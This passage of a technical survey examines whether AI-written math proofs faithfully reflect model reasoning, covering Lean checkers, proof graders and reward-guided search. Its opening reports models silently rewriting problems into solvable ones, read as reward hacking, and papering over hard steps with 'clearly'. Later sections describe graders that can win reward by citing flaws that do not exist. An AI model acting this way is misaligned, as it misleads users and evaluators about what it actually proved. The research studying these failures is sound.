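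An and colleagues do not report how often this behaviour occurred, but they considered it serious enough to add a word-by-word comparison of the original and final statements. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a similar case from First Proof, in which some runs replaced the polynomials in the question with related ones, turning it into a problem with a known solution. Unlike the statements in the altered-theorem tests, these had not been made false, so the models were not repairing an error in the question.

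An and colleagues interpret these changes as a form of reward hacking, in which a model produces something that looks successful instead of doing the task. That is plausible, but a model that misread the problem would write the same text. They also observed that models tended to write "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" at the hardest steps and to give excessive detail on easy ones. This is harder to attribute to carelessness, because an author who left out only what was obvious would do the opposite.

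### Three explanations for a gap

The gap in step 9 of the Putnam solution could have arisen in at least three ways. The model may have mistakenly treated one failed trial as sufficient. It may have been able to justify the claim but left the justification out, as mathematicians do with routine steps. Or it may have reached the conclusion some other way, perhaps by guessing that only n = 1 works, and written step 9 afterwards to support it.

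These explanations have different consequences for faithfulness. If the failed trial led the model to its conclusion, the trial is a bad reason but a faithful one, though the words about careful examination are still misleading. If the model left out its justification, the account is incomplete, and if it guessed and added an argument afterwards, the account is unfaithful. All three produce the same text, so a reader can't tell which explanation is correct. Discarding wrong answers makes an undetected error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a bad generalisation can happen to be true.

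Controlled tests can separate them better:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | In a fresh conversation, mix the step with valid steps and ask which are invalid | The model accepts it about as often as the valid steps |
| Omitted justification | Ask for a proof that 2a² + 3b² = 4c² has no solutions, then replace 4 with 11, which makes the claim false | The model proves the first claim and rejects the second |
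| Conclusion reached some other way | Cut the solution off before step 9 and ask for the answer; separately, replace the trial in step 9 | The answer is already n = 1, and it stays the same whatever step 9 contains |

The altered equation has the solution a = 2, b = 1, c = 1, but the trial with a = 1 and b = 2 still fails because 14 is not 11 times a square. A model that generalises from that trial would therefore still claim that no solutions exist. None of these tests is decisive alone. For example, a model that can prove the claim on request may not have had the proof available when it wrote step 9.

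For a proof of a given theorem, the last test would have to be a step intervention scored on the later steps.

### The 722 manuscripts

All of these tests require access to the model, which readers of the largest collection of AI-written proofs do not have. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release also included formal Lean versions of many proofs, an estimate of the computing used, statistics on attempted problems, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

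Ten summaries cover less than 3% of the families. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the prompts are available only for the same ten results, and they object to calling compressed summaries "reasoning traces". Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* instead reports that OpenAI did not release the prompts it used. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing all the prompts and reasoning.

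For the other 362 families, readers can check whether a proof is correct but have no record of how the model found it. The ten summaries are themselves rationales, and someone would have to test their faithfulness against the full traces. Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read as mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

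Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If the theorem still holds after a repair, the three explanations apply again. The model may have made a harmless slip or reached the result by a route that the manuscript doesn't show, and outsiders can't rerun the model to find out.

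Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has also called for OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The failed attempts themselves would be useful for studying faithfulness, because most of the shortcuts in the repeated Putnam runs led to wrong answers.

An earlier result from the same model shows that a finished proof may reveal little about how it was discovered. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. OpenAI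 responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, readers cannot tell which proof, if either, reflects how the model first reached the result.

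## Studies of proof checkers, formal and informal

A Lean proof can be valid and still differ from the paper it accompanies, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof reportedly did. Checking a proof with Lean or a proof grader (a language model that judges complete proofs in ordinary language) takes less compute than rerunning the model for every altered step. It would therefore be useful if a passing verdict were also evidence that the proof reflects how the model reasoned.

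A proof checker can't establish on its own whether a proof is faithful to the model's reasoning, because it receives only the text. Suppose one model works out a four-line proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and another recites the same four lines from memory. A checker can't distinguish between the two proofs. Checkers can still support a faithfulness test, for instance by establishing whether an altered theorem is true.

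### What Lean's acceptance establishes

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and its proof is an object of that type. Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, verifies that the object has the right type. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal by definition, a rule called proof irrelevance.

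This rule means that later theorems can rely on a result without depending on how someone proved it. If a mathematician replaces the proof about k with one that checks the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7, every theorem that uses the result still holds. The rule also means that any property Lean's logic can express holds for both proofs or for neither, so the logic cannot determine whether a proof uses the fact that k(k + 1) is even. A separate program can still search the proof's text for that line.

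### Following an informal proof in Lean

Making a formal proof follow a particular informal argument takes requirements beyond those Lean imposes. Mao and colleagues, whose three Lean proofs of Euclid's proposition about equal angles appeared earlier, set out five such requirements. They first divide the informal proof into short pieces.

| Condition | Requirement | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pieces, joined in order, make up the whole informal proof | a script |
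| Atomicity | Each piece makes one assertion, together with any assumptions it rests on | human experts |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean version of each assertion and assumption has the same meaning as the original | human experts |
| Order | The Lean assertions follow the original order, with extra steps allowed in between | a script |
| Citation | If a piece cites an earlier proposition, that proposition appears in the Lean proof before the piece's assertion | a script |

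Mao and colleagues describe these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and the odd-number theorem shows why. A Lean proof could state all four lines about k in the right order, prove the last one by checking remainders without using the other three, and still meet all five conditions as written. In their system, Pistis, a language model chooses the premises for each step, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

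Pistis works in two stages. Language models first write an outline in Lean with one unproved claim for each assertion, and experts have the models correct it where necessary. The models then prove the claims in order, splitting a claim into smaller ones when a 30-second automatic search fails. If they still can't prove a claim, the system can try to refute it by proving its negation or by finding a geometric configuration that satisfies the theorem's hypotheses but violates the claim.

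Mao and colleagues applied Pistis to 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. For Book I, they compared the results with LeanEuclid, an earlier set of formal proofs that also aimed to be faithful. Fourteen researchers and students judged pairs of proofs for 30 propositions without knowing which system had produced each proof. They gave Pistis an average of 4.52 for how closely its steps followed Euclid's, against 3.68 for LeanEuclid, and preferred Pistis overall in 62.2% of comparisons.

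The work also exposed at least 52 gaps in the *Elements* or its translation. In one case, the translation justifies cutting a line in half by citing Proposition 9, which is about cutting an angle in half. It should cite Proposition 10. Pistis also refuted an AI-written proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, because the proof claimed a certain angle was a right angle. An ordinary automated prover could have proved the theorem another way without revealing the error.

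This is good evidence that formalisation can test an argument as written, at least in Euclidean geometry when experts check the outline. But comparing two texts doesn't show how a model reached the theorem.

### Using Lean on single steps

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use Lean for the narrower task of finding the first error in an informal proof. They identify two ways Lean can mislead a tester.

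One is checking too large a claim. Suppose a proof of the odd-number theorem includes the false line that k(k + 1) is divisible by 4. If the tester asks an automated prover only whether 8 divides n² − 1 when n is odd, the prover will succeed and the false line will go unnoticed. The other is a translation that changes the meaning. If the translation leaves out the word "odd", Lean can refute the resulting statement, and the tester may blame a sound step. *FaithSieve* addresses both problems as follows:

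1. A language model splits the proof into small transitions and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each transition is. The program selects the earliest suspicious one and a few that precede it.
3. For each selected transition, the model writes out the claim that must hold, such as "if n = 2k + 1, then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)".
4. The model translates the claim into Lean, and a semantic checker, which is also a language model, scores the translation. If the score is too low, the model tries again.
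5. If the translation passes, a proof-search agent tries to prove it in Lean, or to disprove it if the transition looked wrong. A failed search counts as inconclusive.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model makes a judgement from all the evidence.

The translation's score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = √(P · C) · H

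P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, and C how well it preserves the conclusion. H is the average of five broader ratings, such as whether an implication runs in the right direction. Suppose the claim is that 8 divides n² − 1 if n is an odd integer, and the translation omits "odd". The translation keeps only one of the two premises, so P is 0.5. If C is 1 and H is 0.9, the score is about 0.64.

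Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 Olympiad-style proofs written by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first error or found none. The table gives the share of proofs for which each version identified the step with the first error or correctly found no error.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges the whole proof directly | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small transitions, without Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
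| Lean, without small transitions | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Lean and small transitions, with a looser translation check | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |

With GPT-5.4, Lean improved the results only when the system checked small transitions and filtered the translations strictly. Without either safeguard, the system did worse than GPT-5.4 judging the proof directly. Most of the gain for the smaller Qwen model came from splitting the proof and required no formal checking. The full system with GPT-5.4 did similarly well on 200 university-level proofs, raising accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5%.

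On the Olympiad set, direct judging and the full system each accepted 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. The full system wrongly rejected 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for direct judging, and was better at locating the errors it detected.

The translation check is also weaker than these results might suggest. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and found that the check had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. About 89% of the accepted translations were faithful, only slightly more than the 85% in the whole sample. Some unfaithful translations added an assumption that made the claim easier to prove, and others were trivially true.

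The full system used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging with GPT-5.4, but extra computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. On a separate set of 200 reasoning problems, Qwen3.5-9B reached 61.0% with *FaithSieve* but only 51.0% when it used about the same number of tokens for 241 direct judgements and took the most common answer. More votes did not help because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

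*FaithSieve* can help a tester choose where to intervene by showing that a written step is invalid, but it can't show whether the model relied on that step.

### Translators that repair errors

A formal check of a model's reasoning is useful only if translation into Lean preserves the reasoning's errors. Cornish and colleagues built *FaithformBench* to test this. They took 1,179 solutions that human experts had found free of errors, split them into 12,784 reasoning steps, and had GPT-5.2 write a false version of each step. Eight translation systems then turned both versions into Lean statements, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each statement.

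The translator has introduced an error if a valid step becomes a false statement, and has silently corrected one if a false step becomes a true statement. This differs from the silent corrections in step interventions, which happen in the model's own reasoning. The benchmark does not detect changes in meaning that leave the truth value the same.

Among the four translators trained for Lean, Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps, but it also silently corrected the most false steps on the three harder datasets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce provable statements encourages silent correction. Part of the pattern may also arise because a translator that often fails to produce valid Lean has fewer chances to correct anything. The general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had significantly lower rates of silent correction.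 Those two also did better overall than Goedel on every dataset, so a translator can preserve both valid and invalid steps reasonably well.

The ranking of the specialised translators does not seem to depend on how the researchers made the false steps. It stayed the same when a simple program, rather than GPT-5.2, altered the numbers and symbols. Three language models also judged that 97.8% of GPT-5.2's alterations made the step false.

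The benchmark's overall score is a lower bound on the rate of unfaithfulness, so only a high score is conclusive. A translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score of zero, even though its translations contained none of the mathematics.

A newer benchmark, from *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), tests directly for changes in meaning. Experts matched phrases in 460 mathematical statements and definitions with the corresponding parts of their Lean versions and marked every mismatch. In one example, a textbook allows vector spaces over either the real or the complex numbers, but the Lean version in ProofNet, an established dataset, covered only the complex numbers. Experts on a later project corrected it.

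Of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding such defects, but it found all of them in only 34.3% of the defective items. For items with two or more defects, the rate was 4.5%, which implies a rate of about 70% for items with one. Models also tended to give a definite verdict when they had too little context for one. The best model recognised only 28.2% of the cases in which the missing context could have changed the answer. These results are from October 2026, so current models still have difficulty checking that a Lean statement matches its informal source.

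### Training a model to grade proofs

Proof graders avoid translation, and they turn checking back into a labelled task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the grader receives a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

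The training problems came from a pool of 17,503 competition problems. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the grader's, then the grader, provided that it followed the required format, earned a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws the proof doesn't have.

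To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Since the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train the first grader and to measure its improvement, ratings from mathematicians would be stronger evidence. Even if every reported flaw is real, other factors may have determined the first grader's score.

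The researchers also used the grader to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 by describing the proof's flaws accurately, but nothing by claiming it is complete. This rewards honesty about the proof's quality but does not show how the model found the proof.

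*DeepSeekMath-V2* solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing and checking many proofs of each. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's own judgments. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's checks. Repeated checks can still all make the same mistake, as the 241 votes from Qwen3.5-9B did.

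In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained graders on 20,904 proofs with far less expert labour. They kept a proof only if five judgements from three language models agreed, and had people check samples from each source. The largest grader, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of the 238 proofs in their own test set, up from 72.5% before training. A grader that called every proof correct would have scored 59.2%.

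Their reward also depended only on the final verdict, and a random verdict is right half the time. Training could therefore reinforce repetitive or malformed reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. Yang and colleagues added a language model that withholds the reward when the text contains loops, irrelevant insertions or abrupt conclusions. This helps keep training stable but is a weaker safeguard than the meta-verifier, because a fluent analysis can still describe a flaw that isn't there.

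### What graders respond to

High accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that a grader follows the mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that marks a proof correct if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains three hyphens in a row. It marks every other proof wrong. The rule was right 65.07% of the time on a widely used test set, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the most correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

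They therefore used two further tests. One has 204 proofs with more reliable labels. The other has solutions with numerical answers, which count as correct if the answer is right. Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so style and topic don't help the grader tell right from wrong. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, based on the majority of five verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted texts that were correct, and recall is the share of correct texts that were accepted.

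| Prompt | Proofs: precision | Proofs: recall | Numerical answers: precision | Numerical answers: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Proof-grading | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict proof-grading | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Proof-grading, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict proof-grading, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

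Changing the prompt had about as much effect as training. With the ordinary proof-grading prompt, reinforcement learning raised precision on proofs from 22.9% to 54.0%, but the strict prompt reached 57.6% without training. Precision on numerical answers rose by about 2 points, within the normal variation between runs, while recall fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. The trained grader became much stricter but not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect it mainly learned to calibrate its verdicts and recognise signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

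Language models also struggle to judge formal proofs by reading them. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 250 pairs of a correct Lean proof and an incorrect alternative. Some of the incorrect proofs differ from a correct one by one small change, and others have comments that defend the faulty reasoning. In 50 pairs, the alternative is written in Python instead of Lean.

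| Model | Scores the correct proof higher | Prefers the correct proof in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 39.7% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 13.7% | 9.4% |

The last two models specialise in writing Lean proofs, and Ulusan and colleagues conclude that skill at proving theorems does not transfer to evaluating proofs. The lowest scores may be partly due to the test's format. A model that chose at random in each order would succeed 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-Prover did much worse, perhaps because it chose whichever proof came first or failed to follow the instructions. When a model scores the proofs separately, a tie counts as a failure.

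Lean can reject all the incorrect proofs in this benchmark. A learned grader may still be useful for supplying rewards during generation, because Lean gives no credit for partial progress.

### Does a checked proof need a faithful history?

One could argue that none of this requires proofs to be faithful to the model's computation. A proof justifies a theorem through its steps, which are all on the page. A reader who has checked them has every reason the author had to believe the theorem, however the author found the proof. The protocol that accepts valid formal proofs even when hallucinations produced them relies on this reasoning.

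The argument succeeds for a Lean proof of a correctly translated statement. If Lean accepts the proof of the odd-number theorem, evidence that the model recited it from memory gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Mao and colleagues argue that a formal proof is more useful if people can follow its reasoning, and that mathematicians need to understand a proof before they can build on it. They are right that a verdict alone doesn't provide this understanding, but a clear explanation written afterwards could provide it as well as a faithful record of discovery could.

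The argument is weaker for informal proofs, because usually nobody has checked every step. In Mahdavi and colleagues' more reliable set, 46% of the proofs that the trained grader accepted with the ordinary proof-grading prompt were wrong. The best remedy is usually more checking, since a faithful record of bad reasoning would not make the theorem true. Faithfulness matters where the reader has to trust a claim the model makes. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had ruled out every n ≥ 2 "after careful examination", and a reader who could not supply the missing argument had to trust that the examination had taken place.

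Another objection is that the checker may have verified a different statement. The ProofNet example shows that this can happen even in an expert-curated dataset, and the Astra results show that models often miss such changes. But this is a reason to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof by hand and doesn't require knowing how the model found the proof.

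The strongest case for faithfulness is that some readers want to know about the model as well as the theorem. Checking the proof cannot show them how the model will handle a variant of the problem, because the four lines about k would pass whether the model worked them out or recited them.

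## Theory and experiments on reward-guided decoding for proofs

Since no checker can show that a finished proof is faithful, researchers might steer the model towards faithful proofs while it writes. Drift attempts this for classification, where a classifier chooses the label and an expert model scores candidate rationales. Doing the same for proofs requires a reward that a program can compute on an unfinished argument and that depends on how the model reached its proof.

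### Drift's proposal for unlimited answers

In an appendix to *Drift*, Li and colleagues sketch how their method could handle a mathematical problem whose answer may be any number. There is no list of wrong answers for the program to delete, so it makes the expert's answer more probable instead:

1. Take the expert's most probable answer, with probability w₁, and its second most probable answer, with probability w₂.
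2. Multiply the backbone's probability for the expert's first answer by w₁/w₂.
3. Rescale the backbone's probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the expert gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and its next most likely answer 0.2, while the backbone gives "12" a probability of 0.3. The ratio of the expert's two probabilities is 3, and multiplying the backbone's 0.3 by it gives 0.9. The other answers still total 0.7, so the new sum is 1.6 and the new probability of "12" is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56.

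Li and colleagues did not test this on mathematics, and their results with labels are discouraging. They report that blending the classifier's output with the backbone's probabilities, instead of deleting labels, can reduce both accuracy and faithfulness. The ratio is also a weak measure of confidence when there are many possible answers. If an expert gives its first answer only 0.02 and its second 0.01, the program would still double the first answer's weight.

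A proof has no single answer for the program to boost. The conclusion that 8 divides n² − 1 is already in the prompt, and the backbone will almost certainly write it anyway. The program could apply the rule to the next line instead, but one line can be worded in many ways. If the expert splits a probability of 0.9 evenly between "Let n = 2k + 1" and "Write n = 2k + 1", the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the program changes nothing, although the expert is nearly certain of the step. Grouping the wordings would require deciding when two arguments are the same, which also makes counterfactual tests on proofs difficult.

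### How sequential Monte Carlo works

The alternative is to score the whole text as it grows. Drift uses its scores only to choose among finished candidates, but standard sequential Monte Carlo also uses them to copy or drop unfinished ones.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, define what such a search should produce. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the proof y, and let r(y) be a reward, such as 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. The search should return each proof with a probability proportional to

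p(y) · r(y).

The table shows this applied to the odd-number theorem, with invented figures for how often the model uses each method and how often it succeeds with that method.

| Method | Share of the model's proofs | Share of those that are valid | Product | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write n = 2k + 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Check remainders | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 36% |
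| Factor n² − 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 11% |

Running the model many times and keeping only the valid proofs would give the same distribution, but this is wasteful when valid proofs are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo is meant to reduce this waste by scoring partial proofs. The ideal score is the expected final reward if the model finishes the proof unaided, so a proof that has just begun with n = 2k + 1 should score 0.80 here. A process reward model estimates this expected reward. For proofs, the final reward would have to come from Lean or a proof grader, and a grader's mistakes would carry over into the scores for partial proofs.

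The search then works as follows:

1. Start with N copies of the prompt.
2. Have the model add one step to each copy.
3. Give each partial proof a weight equal to its new score divided by its score before the step.
4. Draw N partial proofs at random, in proportion to their weights, putting each one back after it is drawn. Some will appear more than once and others will disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the proofs are finished, and return one of them.

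The division in step 3 avoids counting early scores repeatedly. If a proof's scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, its weights are 1.2, 1.5 and 1.11, and their product is 2, which is the final reward divided by the starting score.

The random draw in step 4 can remove a good candidate. Suppose three partial proofs that 24 divides n² − 1, when n shares no factor with 6, have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the last includes the fact that one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, which is the key to showing that 3 divides n² − 1. The probability that none of the three draws selects this proof is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The probability that all three candidates survive is only 0.18. The model may generate the missing step again later, but only from one of the other partial proofs.

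### How accurate the scores must be

Golowich and colleagues prove a limit on how far the search's output can be from the target. If H is the number of steps and N the number of partial proofs, then

distance ≤ √(H² · C · (D + 1) / N).

The distance is total variation, which Siegel and colleagues used for labels. C is the largest factor by which any single step can multiply the ideal score. D measures how far the actual scores move the search away from the ideal distribution at each step.

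For a 20-step proof with C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 requires 160,000 partial proofs. With 32 partial proofs, the formula gives a bound of about 7, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1. Real searches may do much better than this worst case. If the chance of success is 2% before the model writes the key idea and 60% afterwards, C is at least 30. The guarantee is therefore weakest for proofs that depend on one unexpected step.

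Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, use a different measure of score quality, the Bellman error ε. With ideal scores, a partial proof's score equals the average score after the next step, over all the steps the model might write. The Bellman error measures how far the scores depart from this rule. If a partial proof scores 0.60 and the average after the next step is 0.63, the two differ by a factor of 1.05, so ε is at least 0.05.

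Zhu and Lu show that if ε is at most about 1/T for a text of T steps, the cost of sequential Monte Carlo grows only as a power of T. With a larger error, the cost can grow exponentially. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the model and looks up scores needs time proportional to at least

(1 + ε)^(2T/3).

For 200 steps, this is about 3 × 10²³ when ε is 0.5, but only about 2 when ε is 1/200. Longer proofs therefore need more accurate scores at every step. The condition is also demanding because it must hold for every possible partial text, whereas Golowich and colleagues' D requires accuracy only on average.

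Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of partial proofs. It applies to "myopic" methods, which decide what to keep at each step without using scores from later steps. Even if every score is within a constant factor of the ideal one, no such method can reliably get close to the target with only

log H / (4 log log H)

partial proofs once H is large enough. The paper's abstract calls this a limit on all particle filtering methods (another name for this family of searches), but the theorem covers only the myopic ones. The number itself is also tiny, at about 1.3 for a million steps. The result matters mainly in principle, because it means that no fixed number of candidates is enough for proofs of every length.

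A search can be far from the target distribution and still find right answers. On ten problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the reward model separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Larger values of D often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what their theory predicts. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong attempts but also some correct ones. Losing those does little harm if the aim is one correct number, but it matters more to a reader who wants to learn how the model approaches a theorem, because the remaining proofs may no longer reflect the methods it would normally use.

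### Tree search compared with best-of-N

Best-of-N is a simpler method in which the model writes N complete solutions independently and a scorer picks one. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared it with searches that use scores while a solution is being written. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 23 sets of problems with final answers, and took the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model in the same family.

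| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by the score at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping the 4 partial solutions with the highest total scores | 71.9% |
| Keeping only the best of 6 candidates for each next step | 71.6% |
| Most common answer among 8 solutions, without scores | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a step by completing solutions from it | 71.2% |
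| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution, at any depth | 46.0% |

No tree search did better than best-of-N, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, but the reward model often failed to pick a correct one, so the generating model's ability was not the only limit.

The scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can use the later scores, but a step-by-step search has to rely on the early ones. This is unfavourable for proofs, since Zhu and Lu's theory requires smaller errors as the text gets longer. The correlation was also lower on kinds of problem missing from the reward model's training data, and proofs would probably differ from that data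 more than any of these problems did.

Golowich and colleagues had better results with sequential Monte Carlo, which chooses candidates at random in proportion to their weights and so keeps some weaker ones. They used the same reward model with a smaller, general-purpose Qwen model and ran each method 100 times on every MATH500 problem. With 32 partial solutions, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. Cinquin and colleagues did not test this method. Guidance may also help a weaker base model more. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the better results.

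A better reward model could help more than a better search. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train one to estimate two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks valid reasoning, and that it repairs invalid reasoning. Suppose a proof is certainly valid until the false line n² − 1 = 2k(k + 1), which has a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the reasoning is valid falls to 0.1. If the next line restores the factor of 4, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, it rises again to

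0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815.

Gan and colleagues report that beam search did 5.6% better on average with their model than with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Their model is a tested remedy for unreliable scores, but it does not address faithfulness, because a repair can be any step that resolves or supersedes an earlier error. A correction that does not acknowledge the error could therefore raise the score as much as one that does.

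### Early collapse

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, studied why sequential Monte Carlo often settles on a wrong solution too soon. They cut off solutions to MATH500 problems after 1,000 tokens and estimated how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. The process reward model, again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consistently gave the partial solutions higher scores than these estimates justified. The early weights also varied widely, so a few candidates took most of the places in each draw.

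Entropic annealing makes the candidates' weights more equal when diversity is low during the first half of the search. It measures diversity by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, and adjusts the weights when this falls to half the number of candidates or less. For three candidates, the threshold is 1.5. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an effective sample size of about 2.6, while 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give only 1.2. At the start of a search, the method would change the latter weights to about 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The chance that a particular low-weight candidate disappears in three independent draws would then fall from 86% to 53%.

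They also replace the independent draws with systematic resampling. The program divides a line into segments whose lengths equal the weights, places evenly spaced points along it from a random starting position, and keeps the candidates whose segments contain a point. In the example with 24, this would reduce the chance of losing the candidate with weight 0.2 from 0.51 to 0.40.

The table compares ordinary particle filtering with the full method, which includes both changes.

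| Problem set | 1.5B model: ordinary | 1.5B model: annealed | 7B model: ordinary | 7B model: annealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
| MATH500 | 60.2% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| DeepMath | 22.7% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.9% |

Each figure comes from 128 problems, so one problem changes it by about 0.8 points. The smaller model solved eight more problems on MATH500. The larger model solved only one or two more on each of the three harder sets and did slightly worse on GSM8K. Giannone and colleagues report that the advantage is greater on harder problems, with relative improvements of up to 50%.

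The method can optionally look one step ahead. The model writes one more step for each partial solution, the reward model scores it, and the program multiplies the partial solution's weight by that score before discarding the extra step. Because this version uses a later score, the theorem about myopic searches does not cover it. One step of lookahead may still be too little for a proof whose key idea becomes useful only much later.

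All these remedies improved accuracy on problems with final answers. They could also help preserve different methods of proof, but Giannone and colleagues did not measure that.

### Whether step scores detect missing steps

A reward model that guides proofs should give a lower score when a necessary step is missing. *From Proof to Program* seems to test this. In it, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) had seven models solve competition problems with and without a tool for running Python code. To check their process reward model, they took pairs of solutions that it had judged correct, one written with the tool and one without. They deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps at random and scored the solutions again. The verdicts on the two solutions agreed in 89%, 86% and 81% of pairs, respectively.

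These figures also count cases where the reward model rejects both solutions, so they are not the shares of shortened solutions that it still accepted. If the two verdicts were independent and equally likely to be favourable, 81% agreement could mean that the model accepted about 89% of the shortened solutions, or only about 11%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the test to argue that comparisons between the two kinds of solution are reasonably stable, but it doesn't show whether the reward model detects gaps.

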